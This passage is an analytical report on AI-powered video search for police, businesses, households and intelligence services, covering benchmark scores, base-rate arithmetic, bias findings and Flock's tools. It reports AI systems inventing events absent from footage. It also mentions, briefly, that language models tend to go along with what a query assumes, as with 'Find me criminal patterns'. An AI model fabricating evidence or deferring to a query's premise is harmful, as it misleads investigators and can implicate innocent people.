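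### What a multiple-choice score hides

The search questions have yes-or-no answers. For each question about a person or moment that appears in a video, Park and colleagues included the same question about a video where that person or moment is absent. Guessing would get half of them right, so a score of 49.5% is no better than chance. The other questions are multiple choice, typically with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would get about a quarter right.

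A simple correction allows for this. Suppose the system knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right:

```
accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g
k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)
```

If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 60.5% on the photo searches would mean it knew 21% of the answers, since (0.605 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.21. The same calculation gives 44% for the worded searches and 24% for counting. Real models don't divide neatly into knowing and guessing, but 60.5% on a yes-or-no test is a much weaker result than it looks, because guessing alone would score about 50%.

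A system that correctly answers "not there" gets an IoU of 100% for timing on that question. A program that always answered "not there" would therefore score 50% on the search questions for both accuracy and timing. LLaVA-OneVision, one of the models that Park and colleagues compared, averaged 40.8% for timing on the photo searches and no more than 0.5% on each of the other three kinds of photo question. It presumably earned most of its timing score on the searches by answering "not there".

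The benchmark also lists four possible answers, one of them correct, and an investigator has no such list. Its anomaly questions describe the unusual event alongside three events that didn't happen, whereas someone who asks what was unusual about a recording has to recognise the event without that help. That may be why the anomaly score is so high.

Retrieval results from the same benchmark are more useful for judging a search tool because they involve no guessing. Park and colleagues checked whether the clips that ForeSea fetched overlapped the right moment at all. For worded queries, the top clip overlapped it 52.1% of the time, at least one of the top three 73.9% of the time, and at least one of the top ten 87.2% of the time. In about a quarter of cases, then, the three clips that went to the video model contained none of the evidence. When a clip needed an IoU of at least 30% to count,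 the figure for ten clips fell to 37.7%. These searches covered tracks from only a few minutes of video, which offer far fewer wrong candidates than a city's archive does.

ForeSea's advantage over earlier systems depends partly on which video model those systems use to write answers. Park and colleagues report that ForeSea was 3.1 points more accurate than VideoRAG, an older retrieval system. But when they gave VideoRAG the same video model as ForeSea, it reached 68.1%, two points above ForeSea, although it was still worse at timing.

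### Police body-camera video

UCF-Crime footage comes mostly from fixed cameras, whereas body cameras shake, point the wrong way and lose the scene when an officer grapples with someone. For *EgoPolice* (2026), a study led from Princeton University, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues collected public recordings of real encounters between police and civilians and labelled them second by second. The recordings total 185 hours and come from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help in clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute.

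Of the 12 models the researchers tested, the best identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. The headline finding, that AI missed basic details in one case out of four, is therefore the best models' error rate. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest video models they tried, struggled to recognise that an officer had a weapon out. Chung, a joint first author, says even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for this use. Gonzalez Saez-Diez, the other joint first author, says people will keep doubting a system that fails even once in 20 cases.

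Olga Russakovsky, who led the work, blames the errors on the training video, which is mostly staged, well lit and clear. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the error rates may now be lower.

A British study did test newer models. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, used 27 body-worn recordings from 16 UK police forces, 118 minutes in all. They asked each system to list events of 16 types, such as Taser use, a foot chase or an arrest, with start and end times. A reported event counted as correct if it had the right type and an IoU of at least 30% with an event in the reference list. The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

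```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The best system had an F1 score of 63.1. It combined the researchers' own video and speech models with GPT-5, which sorted the descriptions into the 16 types. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.6 and the weakest system 49.7. For example, a system would score about 63 if it reported 100 events in recordings that contained 100, and 63 of them matched.

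Mustafa and Husain then checked whether each reported event was visible or audible in the recording. For the best system, 13.6% of reported events were neither, and for the weakest, 29.5% were neither. In the example with 100 reports, about 14 would describe events that are not in the footage. About 23 others would describe something that happened but give the wrong type or time, or repeat another report. A search that relies on written records, like the one for police in Rochester, can return an invented event as a match.

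Another AI model judged whether the footage supported each event. It agreed with people on 96 of a sample of 100 events that they had also checked. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 events that people had rejected, but with a sample that small, the true rate of such errors could be as high as one in five. The shares of unsupported events could therefore be higher than reported.

The same systems did much worse on difficult recordings. The best one had an F1 of 68.3 on recordings under two minutes, 53.0 on those over five minutes, and 49.7 where shouting or crowd noise dominated. Its overall score fell to 56.5 without the speech model, so footage from a street camera with no microphone would probably be harder too. The system also attributed 27.7% of spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker, such as crediting a suspect's words to an officer.

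Twenty-seven recordings are too few to support firm conclusions. News outlets had published 24 of them, so severe and unusual incidents are over-represented, and the models may have been trained on some of the footage. Other AI models drafted the reference list and two people corrected it, so it may still omit some of what those models missed. Mustafa and Husain describe the set as a stress test and say it cannot show how reliable such systems would be in operation.

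### Tests of tools that police use

The Princeton team did not test the specialised products that police departments buy, and evidence about those comes mostly from other kinds of study. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of the body-camera review product Truleo, describes how the product works and recommends independent testing of its claimed benefits. Mustafa and Husain cite two US departments that routinely used a tool to analyse body-camera audio, although nobody had assessed its accuracy.

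*Artificial intelligence in police research* comes closer to a test by running an AI program on body-camera video that human observers had already coded for a randomised trial of de-escalation training. Each of the program's five measures correlated with at least one human measure, but several human measures had no apparent relation to any of the program's. The program's measures still led to the same conclusion about the training as the human ones. A trial compares averages over many recordings, so individual mistakes can cancel out, but that can't happen when a detective relies on one clip.

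KnifeHunter, which Mustafa and Husain built with UK law enforcement, shows how search results change when the pictures go from fairly clear to bad. An officer uploads a photograph of a recovered knife, and the software ranks pictures of known knives by cosine similarity, the same measure that footage search uses. The test score is mean average precision. For each query, the testers calculate the precision, or the share of results so far that are right, at the position of each right result and average those values. They then average over all the queries. If the only two right pictures for a query come first and fourth, the precision values are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average for that query is 75%.

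KnifeHunter scored 86.5% on moderately difficult photographs and 65.3% on hard ones. The hard photographs, many of them from real investigations, had odd angles, extreme lighting or most of the knife hidden. Police forces across the UK have used KnifeHunter, but nobody has measured how often its top match is right in the field.

### Queries that tend to fail

In *Understanding the Performance Plateau in Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Pegia, Stefanopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 14 search methods on three collections of general video, such as YouTube clips and film scenes. They graded each query by how far down the results the right video appeared, averaged across all the methods. "A man is playing a guitar" was easy, but all 14 methods did badly on "A puppy is barking at himself in a mirror". Between 41% and 44% of queries that described only one kind of thing, such as a colour or an action,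 were easy. Of the queries that combined several kinds, 70% to 75% were hard. "Man in a red jacket carrying a ladder" falls in the harder group because it combines a colour, an object and an action.

**Counting.** ForeSea got 43.2% of counting questions right, while the same video model working on whole recordings got 56.8%. Retrieval probably hurts here because the system passes on only three clips, which may not show every visit by a person who enters a shop five times. In Park and colleagues' example, both systems counted too few. An operator who needs a count has to find all the clips and count them.

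**Spatial relations.** "A man behind a van" and "a van behind a man" use the same words, so an encoder that mostly learned which words go with which pictures may give the two phrases nearly the same embedding. CLIP's poor results on small details are consistent with this. If the index is built from crops of people, the van may also be outside the crop.

**Negation.** A search can ignore the word "without", as in NVIDIA's yellow-hat example. It is safer to search for what the person wore and reject the wrong clips by eye.

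**Order in time.** Pegia and colleagues found that about three quarters of the queries containing words about time were hard, in the two collections that had such queries. "A man who puts down a bag and then leaves" requires two events in the right order, and a single embedding for one crop can't represent that sequence.

*BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the police camera supplier Axon, summarises a 2025 test in which small vision-language models were good at detecting a fight in the middle of the frame but did worse when something partly hid the event. The paper also describes a model that mentioned one officer in its first description of a night-time arrest. Only when the software asked whether others were present did it report several, based on overlapping voices and a few brief frames. The paper's remedy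 is to generate such questions automatically, which adds another pass over the video. R Street Institute's *Unlocking the full potential of body cameras with artificial intelligence* mentions a serious error in which AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

Systems that write answers can report an event that never happened, which is more persuasive than a poor match from an index search. In one example from Park and colleagues, the video model alone invented a time for a moment that did not occur, while ForeSea correctly answered that there was no such moment.

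A vague word like "suspicious" has no fixed appearance, so the model ranks clips by whatever its training captions associated with the word, which could be a hood, a dark street or a kind of face. Operators can't check these results against the footage the way they can check results for "man carrying a ladder".

### Skin colour, sex and age

Radford and colleagues measured some of these associations in CLIP when they released it in 2021. They gave it 10,000 pictures of faces from a collection labeled by race, sex and age, and asked it to choose among those labels and some they had added, including non-human ones such as "gorilla" and crime-related ones such as "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave non-human labels to about 14% of the pictures of Black people, compared with under 8% for every other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The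 racial pattern was different for the crime-related labels, which CLIP gave to about 25% of white faces and 16% of Black faces.

The results also changed with the choice of labels. People under 20 were the most likely to receive a degrading label, and adding the word "child" to the list greatly reduced how often that happened. In a footage search, the operator chooses the labels with every query.

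The experiment is limited evidence about footage search. It forced CLIP to pick a label for each face, whereas a search ranks many people against one sentence. Street cameras often show clothing better than faces, and the test did not measure the effect of clothing. Companies have since moved to other encoders and trained some of them further, so the size and direction of the differences may have changed.

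Mustafa and Husain chose not to label the race, sex or age of people in their recordings, partly for privacy. They point out that their study can't show whether the systems treat groups differently, and that finding no disparity doesn't mean none exists. They cite earlier research that found unequal error rates in face analysis and speech recognition. The speech recognition errors directly affect body-camera search, because if software mishears one group more often, a search of transcripts will miss more of what that group said.

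### Thirty million tracks and ten true matches

Even a very accurate matcher returns mostly wrong results when right ones are rare. Take the city with 500 cameras, whose archive holds 30 million tracks from one month. Suppose ten of them show the man with the ladder. The software finds 90% of true matches, and it wrongly accepts only 0.1% of the tracks that show someone else. The precision is:

```
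precision = (recall × T) / (recall × T + f × (N − T))
```

N is the number of tracks, T the number of true matches and f the false positive rate, the share of non-matching tracks that the software accepts. The search returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 true matches and 0.001 × 29,999,990, or about 30,000, false ones. Its precision, the share of returned clips that are right, is 0.03%, or roughly one in 3,300. The software still judges 99.9% of tracks correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure.

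At five seconds a clip, an officer would need about 42 hours to look through the results. That is far less time than watching the whole month of footage would take, and a murder team might well accept it, but it is too long for most burglaries. For half of the returned clips to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 3,000, to about 3 in 10 million.

If the witness remembers the street and the time, the detective can search two hours of footage from each of 10 cameras. At 2,000 tracks per camera per day, spread evenly, that is about 1,670 tracks. If three of them show the man, the same software returns, on average, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 true matches and 0.001 × 1,667 = 1.7 false ones, so precision is now about 61%.

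| | Whole archive | 10 cameras, two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks searched | 30,000,000 | about 1,670 |
| True matches present | 10 | 3 |
| True matches returned | 9 | 2.7 |
| False matches returned | about 30,000 | 1.7 |
| Precision | 0.03% | about 61% |

The software is the same in both columns, so most of the narrower search's precision comes from the witness's memory. That search misses the other seven passes, and it misses the man altogether if the witness has the wrong street or evening.

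The 0.1% rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends on the query. "Man in a dark coat" will match a large share of the people on a winter street. Errors can also repeat: for example, a window cleaner in a red jacket who passes six cameras twice a day for 20 working days leaves 240 tracks, and if the software accepts one, it is likely to accept many of the others.

At this scale, small differences in false positive rates between groups also produce large differences in the number of wrong clips. If two groups each account for 10 million tracks, and the false positive rate is 0.10% for one and 0.15% for the other, the search returns 10,000 wrong clips of the first group and 15,000 of the second.

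### What ranking changes

Most products sort the tracks by score and show the first 10 or 50 instead of returning 30,000 clips. The operator sees the strongest matches first, but the archive's size still affects the results.

Suppose the best clip of the man scores higher than 99.99% of the tracks that show other people. In the narrow search, 0.01% of 1,670 tracks is less than one, so his clip will probably come first. In the whole archive, 0.01% is 3,000 tracks, which all rank above his clip and put it on page 301 at ten results a page. A second model that checks only the top five results will not check his clip.

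How quickly ranking gets worse as an archive grows depends on how distinctive the query is. When Mustafa and Husain added about 125,000 other pictures to KnifeHunter's 25,000, the score fell by 0.8 points for the moderately difficult photographs and 1.9 for the hard ones. These losses are small, but each query was a photograph of one object, which carries more detail than a sentence. An archive of 30 million tracks is also 200 times the size of the enlarged collection.

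Researchers used language models to rank New York police body-camera recordings for review, based on what people said in them. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops known from manual audits by viewing a quarter of the footage. A random quarter would have contained about a quarter of those stops, so the ranking roughly doubled the number found. Almost half of the known stops could still be in the footage that nobody viewed.

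The researchers could measure what they missed because people had already audited the recordings by hand. A detective has no such audit to check the results against. If a search for a man with a ladder doesn't show him on the first page, he may never have passed a camera, the tracker may have lost him, or his clip may be on page 301. The first page looks the same in each case, so "no match found" in a case file is weak evidence that someone was not there.

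The wrong clips are also hard to judge. The software picks them from footage of millions of people because they resemble the description, so the first page may show ten men in red jackets with something long under one arm. The operator can't tell from that page how many more such men appear further down. A clip that would look like a remarkable coincidence in two hours of footage from one street is ordinary in a month of footage from a city.

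Mustafa and Husain raise a related worry about time stamps that link a claim to the right few seconds of video. These links make a claim easy to check, but they may also make a wrong claim look as if someone has already checked it. They did not test how reviewers behave, but they cite research showing that people rely too much on automated aids.

A police force can estimate recall for itself, but only with cases whose answer it already knows. If ten tracks in 30 million are right, a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. Instead, an officer could carry a ladder past 20 cameras on a wet evening, and a colleague who doesn't know the route could then search for him. If the colleague finds 12 of the 20 passes in the first 50 results, recall within those results is 60% for the force's own cameras, weather and software, at least when searching for a man with a ladder.

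## Who uses it and what they search for

American public-records laws let anyone request a police department's query log, so outsiders know more about police searches than about anyone else's. Hospitals, landlords and householders don't have to answer such requests, and most information about their searches comes from the companies that sell them the tools. Information about intelligence services' searches comes mainly from officials who speak to reporters anonymously.

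### What police type into Flock's search box

TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* puts Flock Safety's network at about 120,000 cameras across the United States. The company's *FlockOS* page lists more than 4,800 connected agencies and more than 5,000 neighbourhoods and businesses. The camera total includes both licence plate readers and full video cameras, and the type of camera determines what an officer can search for.

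Flock calls its natural-language search FreeForm. On plate readers it finds only vehicles, such as a "blue car spray-painted with yellow graffiti", according to the company's *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026). On video cameras it also finds people, such as a "man wearing a cowboy hat". Flock suggests putting its video cameras in parks, car parks and intersections, and they can run on solar power where there is no electricity supply. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* identifies the camera used for the people searches as the Condor, which can automatically zoom in on people and vehicles. The larger picture should make a passer-by easier to match to a description.

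Officers using Flock Safety can search cameras belonging to other agencies, campuses, businesses and neighbouring properties if the owners have agreed to share them. The company also accepts video from other makers' equipment. 404 Media's July 2026 article *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that some police searches for people covered many hundreds of cameras at once. At the 2,000 tracks per camera per day assumed earlier, a week's footage from 500 cameras would contain seven million tracks.

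404 Media reviewed data on officers' searches and found that they had looked for people "at least hundreds of times". One officer typed "person on skateboard", and others described a heavily built man in a black and white hat and someone in a builder's hat and an orange vest. Jalopnik reports other searches from the same data, including "male with tattoos" and one for a white woman with blonde hair, a grey shirt, black shorts and blue and white shoes.

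Most of these could have come from a witness or an emergency call, which is the use Flock advertises. They vary widely in how much they narrow a search. The woman's description has five or six features and might match a handful of people in a town on a given day. "Male with tattoos" would match thousands, though the officer who typed it presumably also knew a place and a time.

Some searches mentioned race or signs of a person's politics, although Flock says it blocks certain terms of this kind. A search for a political slogan on a hat might be meant to find a robber who wore one or people at a rally, and it's impossible to tell which from the wording alone.

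The 404 Media article includes screenshots from Have I Been Flocked, a website where drivers can check whether an operator has run their plate. Its organisers built it from audit logs gathered by sending records requests to more than 6,500 agencies, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. They caution that the data is incomplete and that agencies often redact it, so "at least hundreds" is a minimum. Nobody outside Flock can tell how many searches the released records leave out, or whether most of the 4,800 agencies have never searched for a person this way, as a total of a few hundred would imply. Reporters also picked out the published queries, so they are a poor guide to the typical search.

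The queries also don't show how the searches turned out, such as whether an officer who typed "person on skateboard" found the right person or what happened to the others in the results.

*Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, September 2026) reported that police had used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. The article gives 1,200 as both the number of logs and the number of cameras, so the scale is uncertain. Loitering depends on how long someone stays in a place and why, but a picture of a man standing on a corner looks the same whether he has been there for ten seconds or two hours. An officer who wants to find loiterers therefore has to watch the clips or search for the same man repeatedly.

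The benefit is easier to see for vehicles. A police operator in Elk Grove, California, says in a testimonial on Flock's site that finding one car could mean going through 6,000 plate-reader results, whereas FreeForm brought up three cars. Flock chose the quotation, and the operator doesn't mention how often the right car is missing from the three. But a plate reader takes close, well-lit pictures that show details such as a dented door or a roof rack, while a street camera at night often doesn't show a person's clothing clearly.

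### Alerts for anyone who fits

In September 2026, WIRED published a reconstruction of part of Flock's police interface, based on the code that Flock's servers send to an officer's browser. A browser needs the code for every form, button and label it draws, so the reporters could see which screens Flock had built. They couldn't see the matching itself, which happens on Flock's servers, and they couldn't tell from the code which departments have a feature switched on or how often officers use it.

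One of the screens showed what TechRadar describes as an "AI-powered watch list", which is a standing query. An officer marks out part of a city on the map and enters a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", and the system watches the video cameras there until someone who fits appears. Flock's own marketing confirms that it sells something similar, because the FreeForm page offers alerts "when your suspect appears". The code also shows that an officer can choose the area to watch, and its example is so broad that it describes an occupation.

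Police already use plate readers that compare each passing licence plate with a list of wanted vehicles. A plate belongs to one car, so an alert usually concerns the right one unless the camera misread a character. An alert for a description goes off for everyone who fits it. If 1,000 people in scrubs walk past the cameras around a hospital each day, an alert for scrubs will correctly go off 1,000 times. Better matching software would not reduce that number, so the officer would have to add details, shrink the area or limit the hours.

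TechRadar also reports that officers can rate search results for relevance and accuracy, and that the system uses the ratings to refine the list. The ratings give Flock some information about what share of the returned results are correct, but none about relevant footage the search missed.

### OS Investigate

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, first presented this tool under the name NightShift. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, he described it as a way for chiefs to learn what was happening in their city without waiting for the usual crime statistics. An officer could type "Show me residential burglaries in the last seven days", or ask it to move resources in response to recent assaults.

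In August 2026, WIRED reported that the tool, by then called OS Investigate, could do much more. Its reporters, Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron, worked with a security researcher who uses the pseudonym Buchodi. They had no access to the tool itself, so they built a mock-up of the interface from code exposed through Flock's login pages. The mock-up included 69 prewritten prompts that officers could edit before submitting, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*.

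FreeForm starts with what somebody or something looks like. Many of the OS Investigate prompts start with a place, a period and a pattern of movement. The Next Web reports that 19 of the prompts WIRED examined focused on patterns, and that 14 needed no plate, name or physical description. Four of the reported prompts show the range:

| What the search starts from | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
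| A licence plate | Other vehicles seen near that one |
| A neighbourhood and a time of day | The vehicles seen there most often in the past 14 days, as possible witnesses |
| Visits to shops | Vehicles that went to three or more shops in three days |
| Arrest records | People arrested more than twice in two years, a map of their homes, and a detailed "workup" on three of them |

The first is ordinary police work done faster. Suppose a burglar drives one car and a lookout follows in another. A busy road may carry ten cars a minute past a camera, so software that lists every car within two minutes of the burglar's, before or after, finds 40 candidates. Most will still be close to the burglar's car at the next camera on the same road, because they are going the same way. An hour later, at a third camera across town, perhaps one or two will be. The evidence comes from a car staying close to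 the burglar's in different parts of town, so a list of cars near it on a single commuter road proves very little.

The search for cars that stop at several shops starts without a suspect. Thieves who steal for resale may well steal from several shops in a few days, but many other people visit several shops too. If 15,000 private cars use a shopping district over three days and 2% of them stop at three or more shops, the tool returns 300 cars. All 300 match the search correctly, but if one belongs to a gang of thieves, the other 299 belong to people running errands.

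According to Gizmodo, OS Investigate excludes buses, articulated lorries, trailers and vans owned by businesses from its results. This removes many vehicles that would otherwise dominate a list of frequent visitors. Private drivers remain in the results, presumably including people who deliver food in their own cars, whose movements would look a lot like the pattern being searched for.

The tool can then link a vehicle to a person by connecting plate sightings with police case files, arrest records, emergency dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. From a plate it can find names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. Most of this involves searching records rather than video, but a number plate in one of the detective's clips would be enough to connect the two. The plate might lead to an owner who had lent or sold the van.

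Chad Marlow, an attorney at the ACLU, told WIRED that officers could use the tool to go fishing for crimes. He objected in particular to the wording "Find me criminal patterns," which pushes the software to produce some, whereas asking whether it sees any allows for the answer no. His worry is reasonable for any system built on a language model, since such models tend to go along with what a question assumes. WIRED could not see the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, which might keep the model from returning results when the evidence is weak.

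Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described. A spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said the company was still developing OS Investigate with a small group of law-enforcement partners, that the tool was separate from the plate readers, and that its capabilities might change before a wider release. Flock also described it as a way to work across information that agencies can already access. That may be true of each database on its own. An officer could previously have looked up a plate, then an arrest record, then an address, but doing this for 300 shoppers would have taken too much work.

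Police had used FreeForm to look for people at least hundreds of times by July 2026, and a few departments were testing OS Investigate that August. The code is evidence that Flock built the watch-list screen, but how often officers use the watch list is unknown.

### Flock's claim that it does not identify or track people

For years Flock told the public that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals", as quoted by The Next Web. Gizmodo cites Flock's statements that its plate readers do not identify people by their faces or work out who is inside a vehicle. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that Flock has also said its systems for finding suspects by clothing and vehicle movements "cannot" be used to "track people or vehicles over time".

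The narrow claims seem to be right. No reporter covering FreeForm or OS Investigate has found face recognition in either, and a plate reader that photographs the back of a car doesn't identify the driver.

The broad claims are much harder to defend, and some of the evidence against them comes from Flock. On the FlockOS page, a police major in Dunwoody, Georgia, praises the system, saying that officers watched vehicles arrive on the plate readers and "tracked them across the city". Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026), an article for hospital customers, describes FreeForm as "not designed to identify a specific person", but also describes a security team that uses it to "identify and track a reported threat across the property in real time".

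Flock has had to correct itself about vehicles too. In April 2026 a city council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked whether the system produced heat maps of where a vehicle had been. Flock's chief information security officer replied that it did not create a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement. The council approved a contract that evening and revoked it the next day, after learning otherwise. According to the ACLU of Maine, a critic of Flock, the company later admitted that it did have a heat map showing where cameras had photographed a vehicle over periods of up to a month, and called the difference "a minor nuance".

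The dispute is partly about definitions. Flock seems to use "track" to mean following someone continuously and "identify" to mean naming a person from the picture. By those definitions, a series of photographs at 30 intersections is not tracking, and finding "man in camo hoodie" at six hospital doors is not identification. But the police could still find out where someone went last Tuesday if that person drove past enough plate readers.

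### Businesses and landlords

Flock also sells FreeForm to private organisations. Its article on hospitals lists uses for security staff such as investigating workplace violence threats, trespassing, unauthorised access and "suspicious activity". Its examples are a "blue SUV with silver crossbars" and a "man in camo hoodie and orange hat". A hospital gets the same features as a police department: number plates and video in one interface, alerts on matches, and searches across connected sites. If a former patient threatened a nurse by phone and a receptionist remembered his car and coat, the security team could search footage of the car parks and entrances for both, and leave an alert running for the next few nights.

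Other companies sell text search to almost any business with cameras. Axis has put it in the video management software described earlier. Verkada, a Californian company whose customers manage their cameras through a cloud service, added a plain-language search for people and vehicles in 2024. The Chinese manufacturer Hikvision sells a feature called AcuSeek in recorders kept on the customer's premises. A search on a recorder in a shop's back room covers that shop's cameras, while a chain with a cloud account may be able to search all of its branches from one screen.

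Landlords can buy the same products. A landlord who searches footage from the lobby of a block of flats for "person carrying a suitcase" might be looking for a thief who took luggage from a hallway, or checking which tenants have people staying. There is very little evidence of how often either happens. Businesses and landlords keep their own search logs and have no general duty to publish them, and the vendors' lists of uses are advertising.

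Thomas writes that police can directly access privately owned cameras, but only if the organisation that owns them allows it. People other than police may also see the pictures. Dunwoody had agreed to let Flock use its system for testing and demonstrations, and a Flock employee viewed a camera at a Jewish community centre there during one. Flock said that the city had authorised the activity and that the employee viewed the camera only once. It has since decided to train staff to hold demonstrations in more public places, such as retail car parks.

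Businesses can also share information with one another. Flock presents its Business Network as a hub where private organisations work together to solve and prevent crime. Stanley, the ACLU analyst, compares it with the blacklists that employers once kept of union organisers. No reporting has documented such a use of the network. But if a shop circulated a description of a man it suspected of theft, every other member could search for people matching it, and the man would have no obvious way to find out or respond.

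### Doorbells and cameras at home

Household products use the same method on a much smaller archive. In 2024 Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, introduced a search that lets subscribers type what they are looking for in their recordings, such as an animal in the back garden. In 2025 Google added its Gemini model to the app for its Nest cameras, which lets users on the more expensive plan ask in ordinary words what the cameras recorded.

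Search errors matter less at home. A house with three cameras might record 100 clips a day, or 3,000 a month, and somebody who asks when a parcel arrived usually knows the day and can look through that day's clips by hand. Households also know most of the people they record. Both companies offer optional face recognition that labels familiar visitors, while Flock says FreeForm does not include it. A parent who can find "child in a blue coat" on the doorbell camera can also find the babysitter, a teenage son's friends or the neighbour across the road.

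Ring's Search Party feature searches cameras beyond the user's own. It began in 2025 as a way to find lost dogs. When an owner reports a dog missing in Ring's app, software looks for a similar dog in recordings from participating outdoor cameras nearby. If it finds a possible match, it notifies the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip with the dog's owner. Ring turned the feature on by default for outdoor cameras with a subscription, so the software searches neighbours' footage before they choose whether to share it, unless they have turned Search Party off.

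A search by photograph can find a person in the same way it finds a dog. When Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026, critics immediately asked what would stop the company from using it to look for people. Ring answered that the feature was built for dogs and could not search for people.

A few days later, Ring and Flock canceled a partnership they had announced in October 2025. It would have let police departments that use Flock ask Ring owners in a given area for footage of an incident, and owners could have ignored the requests. The companies said the integration would take far more time and resources than expected, and that it never launched, so no Ring videos had gone to Flock. Because the plan only covered requests, it would not by itself have made doorbell recordings searchable through FreeForm, but owners would have lost control of any clips they sent.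 The cancellation did not affect Ring's similar arrangement with Axon, which supplies police cameras.

Ring and Google hold the records of what people search for in their doorbell footage. Only the companies know how many households use these searches and whether people mostly look for parcels or for members of their own household.

### Intelligence services

The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) is the full version of the Financial Times report that Schneier quoted in June 2026. The reporters interviewed nearly a dozen people in four countries, including current and former intelligence officers. These users search cameras that belong to others, often an enemy government.

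According to the article, Israeli intelligence collected large amounts of video from Iran's traffic cameras and used it to help establish where and when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his closest aides on 28 February 2026. He died in an attack on the meeting at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Officers used AI to map Tehran, find patterns in the behaviour of officials' bodyguards and pick out targets from millions of hours of footage. They combined the results with other intelligence, including human sources. The article does not give a typed query that led to the meeting, and outsiders cannot judge how much video search contributed.

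The searches that the report lists go beyond descriptions of clothing. An officer can look for a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or for a recently repainted vehicle. The index described earlier could not answer either query with one comparison, because a single picture of a man in a grey coat does not show that he wore a blue one at noon. The software would have to link both pictures to the same man, using his face, his walk, his phone or an unbroken series of sightings, and then detect that the clothes differ. These systems also use other material, including hacked communications, travel histories and audio from smart devices. Searching video by description may therefore be only the last step, after the system has already identified the people in the video.

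During the war, Israel could also recognise checkpoints run by the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force, after many members stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets. It used traffic and dashboard cameras, car registration numbers, and movement patterns that drones recorded. A search for the jackets would have missed these checkpoints, but cars stopping one after another in the same place would still have revealed them.

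Two companies speak openly about supplying such tools. Conntour, a Tel Aviv start-up with 15 employees, counts Israeli intelligence and Singapore's home affairs ministry among its clients. Its chief executive, Matan Goldner, said the technology can now find the exact moment in thousands of hours of video from thousands of feeds. Airis, based in Washington, sells a system that looks for behaviour matching that of smugglers or cartel members, such as carrying large nylon bags at night. Its co-founder Rotem Abeles said that AI had cut such work from days to minutes within a year. Both executives are describing products they sell, and neither gives an error rate. Many people carry large bags at night for innocent reasons, so a search like Airis's could wrongly flag them.

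Officials who anonymously describe their successes have reason to make the tools sound powerful, since an enemy who believes them may switch off useful cameras. Some of the evidence is more solid. Procurement records show that China is buying software that retrieves footage from written prompts, though the purchases are weak evidence of how it is used. On 26 May the director of Russia's security service, Alexander Bortnikov, told regional security chiefs that "backdoors" in Tehran's video surveillance had helped to locate the dead officials. Two people familiar with the matter said that Russia had shut down parts of the camera system that protects President Putin until engineers could isolate it from the internet.

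For most countries, outsiders can only infer the scale of use. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the London campaign group Privacy International, concludes that intelligence services appear to use AI in many ways, almost entirely in secret. It rates tracking and predicting people's movements as likely capabilities, and outside evidence shows little beyond that.

Iran hacked security cameras in Israel but lacked the means to sort through the continuous stream of pictures, according to people familiar with the matter. Israel had the means but still failed to find Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader behind the attacks of 7 October 2023, although it and its allies searched crowds for his long stride. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. The drone that filmed his last moments did not recognise him because he was wearing goggles and had wrapped a scarf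 over his ears. A search for a man in goggles and a scarf might have found him, but only if someone had known he was wearing them.

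## What investigators gain and what recorded people lose

Police and vendors defend these searches mainly with individual cases, and one of the most persuasive is the shooting at Brown University in Rhode Island. In December 2025 a gunman killed two people there, wounded eight and got away. According to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), police had no name or plate number, only a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched 30 days of pictures from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since 1 December. The pictures showed the full plate, which led them to a rental company, and in less than a week they had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

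The query worked partly because grey Nissans with Florida plates are rare in Rhode Island. A search for a grey Nissan alone would have returned many results.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Gioino that the company helps find missing children and solve murders every day. Searching by description may work best for missing people. A parent knows what the child put on that morning, the relevant footage is a few hours old, and an officer can dismiss a wrong match at a glance. A search can also clear someone. If a suspect says he was buying petrol across town when the burglar climbed the fence, a detective can search the petrol station's footage for his coat. Finding him there supports the alibi, but failing to find him proves little because searches miss many true matches.

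### Evidence that crimes get solved

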